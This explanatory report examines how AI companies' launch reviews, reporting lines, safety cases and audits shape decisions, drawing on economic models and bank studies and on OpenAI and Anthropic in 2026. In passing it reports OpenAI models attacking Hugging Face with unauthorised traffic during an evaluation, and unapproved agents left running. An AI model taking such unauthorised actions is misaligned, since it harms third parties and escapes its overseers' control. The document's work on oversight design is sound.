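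It is also hard to tell a conflict within a company from a risk that the whole company wanted. OpenAI's leaders set the launch date for GPT-4o, and its executives answered the emails about monitoring. Altman has said that his "vibes don't really fit with a lot of this traditional A.I.-safety stuff" (New Yorker, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*). If leaders are more willing to take risks than the safety staff, a hurried launch may be what the company intends. But the executives' views may differ from those of the board or the shareholders.

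None of these cases describes a product team misleading reluctant executives about the risk to get a launch approved, although the incentive model most clearly predicts a bad decision in that situation. Such cases may be uncommon, or executives may usually want the launch as much as the team does. They would also be the hardest for a journalist to discover. An employee who emails a warning and gets a dismissive reply can leak the exchange, but if a team leaves a worrying test out of its report, the people who would have objected never learn about it.

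## Which review processes stop a launch the company would reject?

Even a company that doesn't know what motivates its teams can choose how many people must approve a launch. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organizing fallible decision-makers. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one decision-maker can approve a project, even if another has rejected it.

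Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good launches and 20% of bad ones, and the reviewers judge independently. If a launch needs two approvals, 64% of good launches and 4% of bad ones pass:

0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If one approval out of two is enough, a launch stops only when both reviewers refuse it, so 96% of good launches and 36% of bad ones pass:

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%, and 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%

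The better arrangement depends on how much a bad launch costs. Suppose that, of 100 proposals, 90 would each gain the company $100m and 10 would fail. The table shows the average result per proposal when each failure loses $1,500m, as in the invented security agent example, and when each loses $200m.

| Approval needed | Good launches passed | Bad launches passed | Average if a failure loses $1,500m | Average if a failure loses $200m |
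|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | −$60m | $70m |
| One reviewer | 72 | 2 | $42m | $68m |
| Either of two | 86.4 | 3.6 | $32m | $79m |
| Both of two | 57.6 | 0.4 | $52m | $57m |
| All of three | 46.1 | 0.08 | $45m | $46m |

For dangerous launches, requiring two approvals gives the best result. Requiring a third would save $480m by stopping more bad launches but lose about $1,150m by blocking good ones. For ordinary launches, requiring two approvals is worse than having no review, and the best rule is to let a launch proceed if either reviewer approves. A company should therefore sort launches by how much damage a failure could do before it decides how many people must agree, although a team that can influence the sorting can choose the easier review.

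These figures change if the reviewers don't judge independently. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, two approvals pass 80% of good launches and 20% of bad ones, the same as one reviewer would. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer half the time, 12% of bad launches pass, three times the 4% the company expects if it assumes the two approvals are independent.

Copying is hard to detect in a single decision but shows up over many. Two independent reviewers with these error rates would disagree on 32% of launches. If a company's two reviewers almost never disagree, either both are far more accurate than 80% or one is following the other. The company could find out which by having them record their verdicts before they see each other's.

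Honest reviewers who read the same report can also make the same mistake. If the report leaves out a worrying test result, ten reviewers will miss it as easily as one. AI may make this more common. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that summarise and filter the results of safety evaluations before people see them. They estimate from Anthropic's figures that its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. Senior people still make the go or no-go decisions, but their approvals are less independent than they look if they all rely on one model's summary.

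### Five teams that can each launch alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described what happens when several people can each take an action without the others' consent, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose five teams in a company can each connect a new model to the company's email system, and connecting it would be a mistake. Each team has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to do it. If the teams judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%:

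1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

This can happen even if all five teams want what is best for the company, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If the company required a majority of the five to agree, the chance of a wrong launch would fall to 0.9%. The chance is also smaller when the teams make the same mistakes. If all five relied on one faulty test, it would stay at 10%.

Giving every team a veto can stop many good launches. If five teams each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good launch, 41% of good launches will be stopped. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls decisions about advanced AI, favours the practice before a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket. That makes sense when a failure would destroy the rocket and a hold does little harm. An AI company could similarly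 let any of several reviewers stop a launch for three days, after which a smaller group would have to confirm the refusal. Most wrong refusals would then delay a launch by three days instead of cancelling it.

A team that can resubmit a refused launch gets much the same advantage as five teams acting alone. If a reviewer approves 10% of bad launches and judges each submission afresh, a bad launch submitted five times has a 41% chance of approval. Even when two reviewers must both approve, as with those in the table, the chance that a bad launch gets through rises from 4% on the first attempt to 18% by the fifth.

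Real reviewers remember what they refused, so the chance probably rises more slowly than calculated. The calculation is more accurate if the team can pick new reviewers each time, or if staff turnover replaces them. A ban on resubmission would block many good launches, because the two reviewers refuse 36% of them the first time, and a second attempt would raise the share approved from 64% to 87%. The company could instead send a resubmitted launch back to the same reviewers and require the team to state what it has changed.

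### How a team can weaken a review

The team that wants a launch usually knows most about the system, so it often influences what reviewers see. If a faulty system has a 20% chance of passing each run of a test, a team that runs the test five times and reports only the best result has a 67% chance of reporting a pass. Reviewers can prevent this by asking for every run, or by choosing the tests themselves.

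Evidence can also be weak without anyone selecting it. A model may look harmless because testers didn't get it to perform as well as it could. In a review of its safety policy's first year, included in the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts, but thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that seven of 12 companies had committed to bringing out a model's full abilities in testing.

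A sponsoring team can also weaken a review by setting its deadline, as OpenAI's leaders did when they gave testers a week for GPT-4o. Anthropic's experience suggests a fixed testing schedule can have the same effect. Its policy once required evaluations every three months, and testers finished one set three days late because they wanted to do it better. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change loosened the rule but may have made the tests more reliable.

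Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The comparison would show whether a company was starting its next system before it had dealt with what it found in the last one, which they call review debt. It can't show that a system is safe, since a long review can still be poor. Because teams could manipulate both figures, for instance by reporting that building started later than it did, Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to keep them.

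A team that splits a launch into small changes can keep each one below the level that triggers a full review. Suppose it divides a launch into five updates, each with a 2% chance of causing the $1,500m loss. Each update's risk is below the company's 6.25% limit, but together they have a 9.6% chance of at least one failure. The company should not apply the whole launch's limit to each part. If each update gains only $20m, the company should accept at most a 1.3% chance of failure from each, so it should reject all five.

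If a company compares each update with the last version it properly reviewed, small changes add up, which makes it harder to avoid review by splitting a large change into several updates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does this for public launches by requiring a new risk analysis when a model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already publicly analysed. Anthropic itself decides what counts as significant.

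The team might also call the launch a test, but the name of a stage is a poor guide to how much damage a model can do in it. Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India reached real users before the joint safety board had approved the model, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work, such as training or evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core systems, whether or not customers can also use it. If a review rule used this definition, a team whose agent could change training code couldn't avoid review by calling the agent an experiment.

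### The rules at three developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, give the final decision to different people.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Risk Report by internal experts | Response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold |
| Advice | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | Councils review the plan |
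| Decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more councils approve the plan |
| Power to stop | The decision-maker; the board can reverse the decision | The two decision-makers; in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A council that withholds approval |
| Disagreement | Leadership can go ahead without the advisory group | No stated way to settle a split between the two | No stated order among the councils |
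| Internal deployment | Significant internal agents; since 2026 a safety review before each stage | Models with significantly greater risks of certain kinds | Covers risks from automated research and misaligned models, which can arise in internal use |

OpenAI's rules are spread over several documents. In May 2026 the company supplemented its *Preparedness Framework* with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI complies with laws in California and the European Union. The new document covers models OpenAI has released and some internal models that might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation.

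OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has more power early in the process than at the end. According to the passages METR quotes, the group approves the threat models, which describe how a system could lead to severe harm. So it helps decide which dangers OpenAI tests for, but it can't block the launch of a system that turns out to pose them.

In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI says it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. The advisory group "may" review these decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. The committee is the only one of these bodies that is independent of the chief executive's decision. It can reverse a launch only if it hears about the problem, and OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian trial by chance.

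It is also unclear who now prepares OpenAI's evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team, which tested GPT-4o, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 comes closer to requiring two approvals, because the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. If either can refuse, Anthropic has the hierarchy that Sah and Stiglitz described, but if the officer defers to the chief executive, the chief executive is in effect the only reviewer.

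The approval also doesn't cover every launch in the same detail. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so a model released between reports may rely on an earlier analysis. For models used internally, the next report must explain how the company decided to deploy them and whether the decision still looks reasonable. That check comes too late to stop a bad deployment, but it creates a record of which judgments held up. Any model that does large-scale research without human direction automatically falls within the reports' scope, so a team can't keep it out by rating its risk as low.

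Google DeepMind assigns approval to a group. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes its rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan. The rule names two Google DeepMind councils, one for the safety of very advanced AI and one for responsibility and safety, and a Google council for trust and compliance. It joins them with "and/or", which leaves unclear how many must approve. With the reviewers in the table, 0.8% of bad launches would pass if all three had to approve, and 49% would pass if any one approval were enough.

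Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that the published rules of 12 companies often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and often qualified important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". They scored the rules against 65 criteria, many of them from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, under an earlier version of its policy.

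Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies promise in their documents, not what people do, so a company with a vague document and a low score could still have a strict review. But an employee who wants to stop a launch also has to rely on that document, and a vague one gives the employee little to cite. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best rule any of the 12 had on each point, so companies could make much of the improvement by copying existing rules.

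### Making the team prove its case

When a review consists of a list of tests, the default is to launch unless a test fails, which favours a team that leaves something out. A safety case, a method from industries where accidents kill people, reverses that default by making the launch wait until someone has shown that it is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

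Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that safety cases for advanced AI usually rely on, and the security agent can illustrate each. In an inability argument, the team would claim that the agent can't do serious harm. That fails here because the team built the agent to find security holes. In a control argument, the team would claim that safeguards prevent harm even though the agent could cause it. The team might restrict the agent to code whose owner has given permission, and show that expert attackers couldn't remove the restriction. In an alignment argument, the team would claim that the agent is unlikely to attempt harm on its own. The team would need evidence from situations like those the agent will meet in use, including ones where it could cheat unnoticed.

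This method gives the team a reason to look for evidence it would otherwise avoid. If the team hasn't tested what the agent does with a customer's passwords, its argument has a gap and the reviewer can refuse to approve the launch. The method also applies before a public launch. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and that safety cases can inform decisions about internal use.

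But the team still writes the argument, so it can present the favourable evidence well and mention the rest briefly. As a partial answer, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that any claim of safety should come with a statement of what would show it to be false, so that the reviewer can look for exactly that. Companies could also assign a second team to write the case against the launch. This would double some of the work, but the second team would look for evidence the first had no reason to find.

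Reviewers may also disagree about what makes an argument good enough. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has asked for strong arguments where it used to set fixed safety levels. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge.

OpenAI proposed safety cases in September 2026 and by November listed them among its new processes, which it says slow down its releases but give it greater confidence. Requiring a safety case also leads to more rejections of safe systems, because some teams can't prove that their system is safe. Suppose a reviewer who requires one approves only 60% of good launches and 5% of bad ones. If a failure loses $1,500m, the company gains an average of $46.5m per proposal with this reviewer, compared with $42m with the ordinary reviewer in the table. If a failure loses $200m,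 it gains $53m, compared with $68m. Safety cases are therefore worth requiring for a hacking agent, but probably not for a new chat font.

### Criteria fixed in advance

A team that has spent a year on a model will find reasons to think a disappointing test result doesn't matter. Writing down the pass mark before the test removes some of that freedom. OpenAI defined its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in 2025, well before any of its models came near it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached that level, which meant stronger safeguards. The threshold therefore had an effect even once it had become a heavy burden on the company. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run of one kind in August while it improved its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*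 (2026).

But OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework at the same time. There are good reasons to rewrite rules after an accident, and the new version may be stricter. Still, fixed criteria have the weakness that the company can change them once they start to constrain it. A company could limit this by applying the rules that were in force when it began training a model, and using any looser version only for the next model.

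Criteria also have to specify when safeguards are good enough, not only when a model needs them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use but criticized it for not saying how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Without that standard, the company is left to make the hardest judgment close to the launch date.

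Anthropic's experience shows why companies give up strict criteria. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced much of this with public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, predicted that some readers would be upset about the move away from hard commitments, and pointed out that Anthropic could always have revised them.

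If Anthropic is right about the collective action problem, the strict version would sometimes have stopped a launch that was worth making. The looser version depends on Anthropic's own view of how close its competitors are, and people who want to launch have a reason to think those competitors are very close.

Fixed thresholds also become harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy would have required only above the threshold. A company that does extra work whenever a result is close to the threshold will do some of it unnecessarily, but the people who judge the result will have less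 to gain from deciding that the model falls below the threshold.

The full and rushed tests in the previous section show roughly how much delay is worth accepting. Out of 100 security agents, 92 would pass the full test, including two with the hidden fault. Launching those 92 would bring the company an average of $60m for each of the 100 agents proposed. After the rushed test, the company should refuse all 100 and would gain nothing. If each week of waiting costs $5m per agent, the full test is worth waiting for when it takes less than 12 weeks. This assumes that the test never fails a sound agent and that buyers will still want the product three months later.

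### Written answers to objections

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record each important decision before acting on it. The record would include who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who made the decision, and whether the company could still reverse it. The company would add the outcome later. If the person in charge overrode a warning, the record would include that person's name and reasons.

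Requiring the person who decides on a launch to answer objections burdens a company much less than giving reviewers a veto. An objection doesn't stop the launch, so the process rarely blocks one the company would approve, and a clear answer might take a few hours. The work grows mainly if people object to everything or the decision-maker spends days defending small choices. Letting the decision-maker answer similar objections together would keep it manageable.

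A reply to a warning only helps if it addresses the risk. The reply to the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring explained why the executives were in a hurry, but not why they thought going ahead was safe. A useful rule would require whoever answers a warning to state how likely the harm is, what would reduce it, and why the company won't do that first.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company can log an objection after the decision, so that the record shows someone was heard when it was too late to change anything. They suggest counting how many decisions changed after an objection. This count is more informative than the number of stopped launches, which might be high because reviewers are careful or because teams are careless. But many changed decisions might also mean either that the company listens well or that it produces many bad proposals.

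Written answers don't help when nobody objects. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a scientific panel, set up by the UN General Assembly, on what happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but OpenAI didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Nobody had a clear warning to write down in May, so someone would have needed the time and the duty to investigate a strange observation.

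### A named owner for each decision

When a committee approves a launch, each member can assume that somebody else checked the details. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask for one identifiable person who has the authority to decide and can later be asked why. At OpenAI that person is the chief executive or a delegate. A company can still require two people to approve a launch and make one of them responsible for explaining the result.

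The owner may become as over-cautious as the reviewer in the earlier example. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They want any later inquiry to judge the decision rather than the outcome, by asking whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warnings.

People who know that a launch failed find it hard to judge fairly whether approving it was reasonable. A written forecast would help. If the owner gave the security agent a 5% chance of failure and it failed, that would be only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. But if the owner made the same forecast for each of 40 launches, about two should fail, and if eight did, the company would have good reason to think the owner was too optimistic. A company that makes only a few dangerous launches a year would take a long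 time to build such a record.

Rosenbacke and colleagues say that surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges all sign for their decisions and are no slower for it. They give no measurements to support this, and they acknowledge that the theories behind their proposals don't establish that the proposals would work. Signing takes seconds, so the delay would come from owners who want more evidence before they sign for a launch, which is partly the purpose of the rule.

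Someone also has to own a system after it launches. An AI agent deployed inside a company can keep running after the person who set it up has changed jobs. In a 2026 survey for a company that sells tools to control agents, 82% of organisations said they had found agents running that nobody had approved. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the survey but treat it as rough. They propose that every agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more access than that purpose needs, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. With an expiry date, a forgotten agent shuts down. Some useful agents would stop by accident, but restarting one is usually much less trouble than discovering what an abandoned one has done.

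## Does it matter whom safety staff report to?

Moving reviewers to a different manager can change the result of a company's launch review, even if every step of the review stays the same. If the person who wants a launch also sets the reviewer's pay, the reviewer has a reason to approve it.

Suppose a safety evaluator is testing the invented security agent. The evaluator could be embedded in the product or research team that built the agent. They could also work in a separate safety division whose head reports to the chief executive, or in a function whose head reports directly to the board, as in internal audit. Companies mix these arrangements, but the simple forms work roughly as follows.

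| | Inside the product or research team | Safety division under the chief executive | Function with direct access to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Sees the agent as the team builds it; the team leader decides what others hear | Sees what the team submits and whatever else it has a right to inspect | Can ask for any record, but usually arrives late |
| Budget | Comes out of the team's own staff and computing power | Chief executive weighs it against other divisions' requests | Board approves it |
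| Pay and promotion | Team leader decides | Head of safety decides; the chief executive decides the head's | Head of the function decides; the board decides the head's |
| A warning goes to | Team leader | Chief executive | Directors |

An evaluator embedded in a product team might hear early on that engineers plan to let the agent store customers' passwords, and talk them out of it before they write the code. But the team leader, who would lose a bonus if the launch slipped, also rates the evaluator's performance. Even if the leader never threatens anyone, when two evaluators want the same promotion, the one who helps the team launch on time will look like the better colleague.

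If the evaluator works in a separate division, the team leader no longer decides the evaluator's rating. However, the evaluator may not learn about the passwords until the team submits its report, and may never learn about them if the report leaves them out. A separate division also doesn't protect safety staff from pressure from the company's leaders. OpenAI's leaders set the launch date for GPT-4o themselves, and a head of safety who thinks such a date is too early has to raise the objection with the people who chose it.

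Directors can protect an evaluator from the chief executive because they can replace the chief executive. But directors work part-time, few of them can judge a test result, and most of what they know about the company comes from executives. Safety staff who report to them need their own access to the company's records, or they will only repeat what the executives have already said.

### When an independent risk manager fails

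Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, used an economic model of a trading floor to study when independent risk management fails. A trader chooses between two assets, only one of which will pay off. The assets have the same average payoff, but one can gain or lose more. A public signal predicts which asset will pay off and is right more than half the time. The trader earns a reward if her asset succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so she leans towards the riskier one.

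A risk manager can refuse the purchase. He also earns a reward when an asset he approved succeeds, but approving it uses capital that other traders could have had. He learns the cost of that capital after the trader has chosen, and approves if his expected reward exceeds that cost. If his reward is about the same for either asset, he is more likely to approve the one the signal favours. The trader knows this and may choose that asset to avoid a refusal, so an independent risk manager can improve her choices without refusing anything.

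When the signal favours the safer asset, the trader chooses it if:

θ × F(θh₂) × g₂ > (1 − θ) × F((1 − θ)h₁) × g₁

θ is the chance that the signal is right, g is the trader's reward for a success, h is the risk manager's reward, and F(x) is the chance that the capital costs less than x. The number 1 marks the riskier asset and 2 the safer one. Each side is the asset's chance of success times its chance of approval times the trader's reward.

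To apply this to an AI company, suppose a team can propose a cautious or an ambitious version of the security agent, and tests that are right 70% of the time favour the cautious one. Suppose also that the reviewer's chance of approving a version is proportional to the reward the reviewer expects from it. The table shows how much larger the team's reward for success would have to be with the ambitious version than with the cautious one before the team proposed the ambitious version.

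| Reviewer | Reward at which the team switches to the ambitious version |
|---|---|
| No reviewer | 2.3 times the cautious version's |
| Earns the same from either version | 5.4 times |
| Earns twice as much from the ambitious version | 2.7 times |
| Earns three times as much from the ambitious version | 1.8 times |

A reviewer with no preference between the versions more than doubles the temptation the team can resist. A reviewer who earns three times as much from the ambitious version makes the team's choice worse than having no reviewer, because they approve that version more readily than the cautious one. An evaluator whose wealth depends on one flagship model is closer to this case than an evaluator on a fixed salary.

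Independence can also fail when the reviewer has no stake in the outcome. Landier and colleagues show that the risk manager restrains the trader less if the trader's pay rises more steeply with success, or if the risky asset becomes riskier around the same average. For an AI company, this means that an independent reviewer has the least influence over proposals for high-variance launches, which most need that influence. A company also weakens its reviewers if it rushes its tests and makes them less accurate. If the tests were right only 60% of the time, the limit for a reviewer with no preference would fall from 5.4 to about 2.3.

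The trader can also win over the risk manager by offering him something, such as a better-paid job on the trading floor. The larger her reward from the risky asset, the more she can offer. Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised bets lost the French bank Société Générale about €5bn, had moved to trading from the back office. The bank's inquiry found that a member of its control staff had colluded with him. In an AI company, an evaluator who hopes to join the product team has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even without an explicit offer.

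Landier and colleagues propose raising the cost of capital for any asset that goes against the signal, which makes the risk manager more reluctant to approve it. In their model, a large enough surcharge always works. Before the financial crisis, by contrast, the Swiss bank UBS passed on its cheap funding to its business units without adjusting for how they used it. An AI company could charge extra monitoring to the budget of any team that proposes a launch despite a poor test result.

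The model assumes that the risk manager has a veto and sees the same signal as the trader. Reviewers in AI companies may have neither advantage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, has no veto. The team under review also often runs the tests or decides which results to pass on, so an independent reviewer who can refuse a launch may not know there is a reason to.

### Banks with stronger risk officers

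Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined whether banks with powerful risk managers did better in the financial crisis. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts about a bank into an index:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the whole bank;
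- whether that officer was a senior executive;
- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

The study measured tail risk, a bank's exposure to very large losses, by the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had a smaller share of bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets, and better returns for shareholders. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next, after controlling for size and other characteristics.

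Many risk officers had little standing in their banks. Banks had a risk officer in about 81% of the yearly observations, but the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about 21%. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, which found fewer defaults where the risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay.

A cautious bank might both avoid risky assets and give its risk officer more power, so the officer may not be the cause of its better results. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks that had high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following decade, which suggests a lasting difference in attitude. To account for this, they compared each bank with itself over time and used statistical methods meant to isolate the effect of the index. They conclude that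 changes in the banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole result, but accept that the two explanations are very difficult to tell apart.

The chief executive's character may influence both. Bushman, Dey and Smith (2017) found that the same index fell after a chief executive they classed as materialistic replaced one who wasn't. If a new chief executive can weaken the risk officer, the officer's power partly reflects what the chief executive already wants.

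The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a stricter test. It required listed American banks with at least $10bn in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50bn to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. The data covered 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Risk fell after the law passed, but neither the committees nor the risk officers appeared to have caused the fall. One of the paper's methods gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased risk.

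These results are compatible with those of Ellul and Yerramilli, whose index mostly measured how important the risk officer was. The law made banks create the post, but a bank that appoints a risk officer only because it has to may give the officer little power. The law also required the officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents whether officers did.

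Neither study therefore tests reporting lines directly. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a 2012 study that comes closer, in which Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008. That study has the same weakness as the index, since a board that wants to hear from its risk officer probably differs in other ways too. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a risk officer and attributed this to "moral licensing", the feeling that a good deed entitles one to take liberties. An AI company could likewise take more risks after announcing a new safety division.

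### OpenAI's changes in July and August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams under Amelia (Mia) Glaese, who had led its alignment work and became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo that Wired obtained, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

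Chen said OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Bringing the teams together would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". This earlier role is the best argument for embedding them. An evaluator who first sees a model in the week before its launch can do little except pass or delay it, while a colleague involved during training could have changed how it turned out.

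*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, published in the newsletter aidatumpoint, objected that Glaese reports to Chen, so the safety teams now answer to the executive in charge of building the models. The same vice president manages both the evaluators, who may want another month, and the researchers, who may want to continue. She is held responsible for delays as well as accidents, so she may weigh them more fairly than someone responsible for only one. But she can also settle the disagreement herself, and the chief executive may then receive a single recommendation without learning that anyone objected. Two separate divisions would be more likely to take the disagreement to the chief executive.

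The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which is disputed, and that senior staff in other teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI described this as "streamlining" before its planned stock market listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic in February and stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

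OpenAI said in its denial that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, noted that the two sides dispute whether a Preparedness team still exists, but not that different people lead these areas. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI's denial appeared.

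Safety staff's incentives depend less on their team's name than on who combines its findings and where those findings go next. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture, but OpenAI says that Jain does. If the July arrangement still held, a warning from the head of biological testing would pass through Jain, Glaese and Chen before reaching the chief executive. If each of the three passed on nine out of ten warnings they received, more than a quarter would not get through.

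OpenAI had put all its safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, with Sandhini Agarwal as chair, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Agarwal left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A new head of a review body knows less about past warnings and has had less time to earn colleagues' trust, so frequent departures can weaken a safety function even if its place in the organisation stays the same.

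It is too early to judge the new structure by its results. Two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the old structure didn't ensure that OpenAI acted on warnings either. Since the change, OpenAI has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions are what one would expect if Chen is right, but the attack may also explain them.

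### Auditing the company as well as the model

Safety evaluators test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Internal auditors check whether the company's process for finding and controlling risks works, and they report to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) define internal audit as independent assurance about a company's governance, risk management and internal controls. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, banks and public bodies, but they found little evidence that AI developers commissioned checks this broad.

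An evaluator would try to make the security agent attack a system without permission. An auditor would take a sample of past launches and check whether the reports included every test run, whether the person who approved each launch had the authority to do so, and whether the promised monitoring was ever switched on. The audit could uncover results that a team left out of its report, which leaks rarely reveal.

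Auditors can discourage teams from hiding test results without checking every launch. Suppose a company makes 40 launches a year and the auditors examine 10 at random. If a team hides a result in one launch, there is a 25% chance that the auditors will examine that launch. If it does so in four launches, the chance that they will examine at least one of them is about 70%. This assumes the auditors can find the missing result, which requires access to the original test logs as well as the team's summary.

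Gomez and colleagues compare audits at three levels.

| Level | What auditors would examine | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether dangerous-capability tests and safeguards are reliable | Quickly, as models and methods of attack change | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium | Medium |
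| Governance | Who can approve or override a launch, and how warnings reach the top | Slowest | Low | Low |

The cheapest audits are the most relevant to misaligned incentives, because they examine who decides and what the decision-maker hears. They can't show that a model is safe, since a company could follow a perfect procedure and still approve a dangerous launch because its tests were poor. Gomez and colleagues therefore see a case for combining the levels of audit, although this costs more in total.

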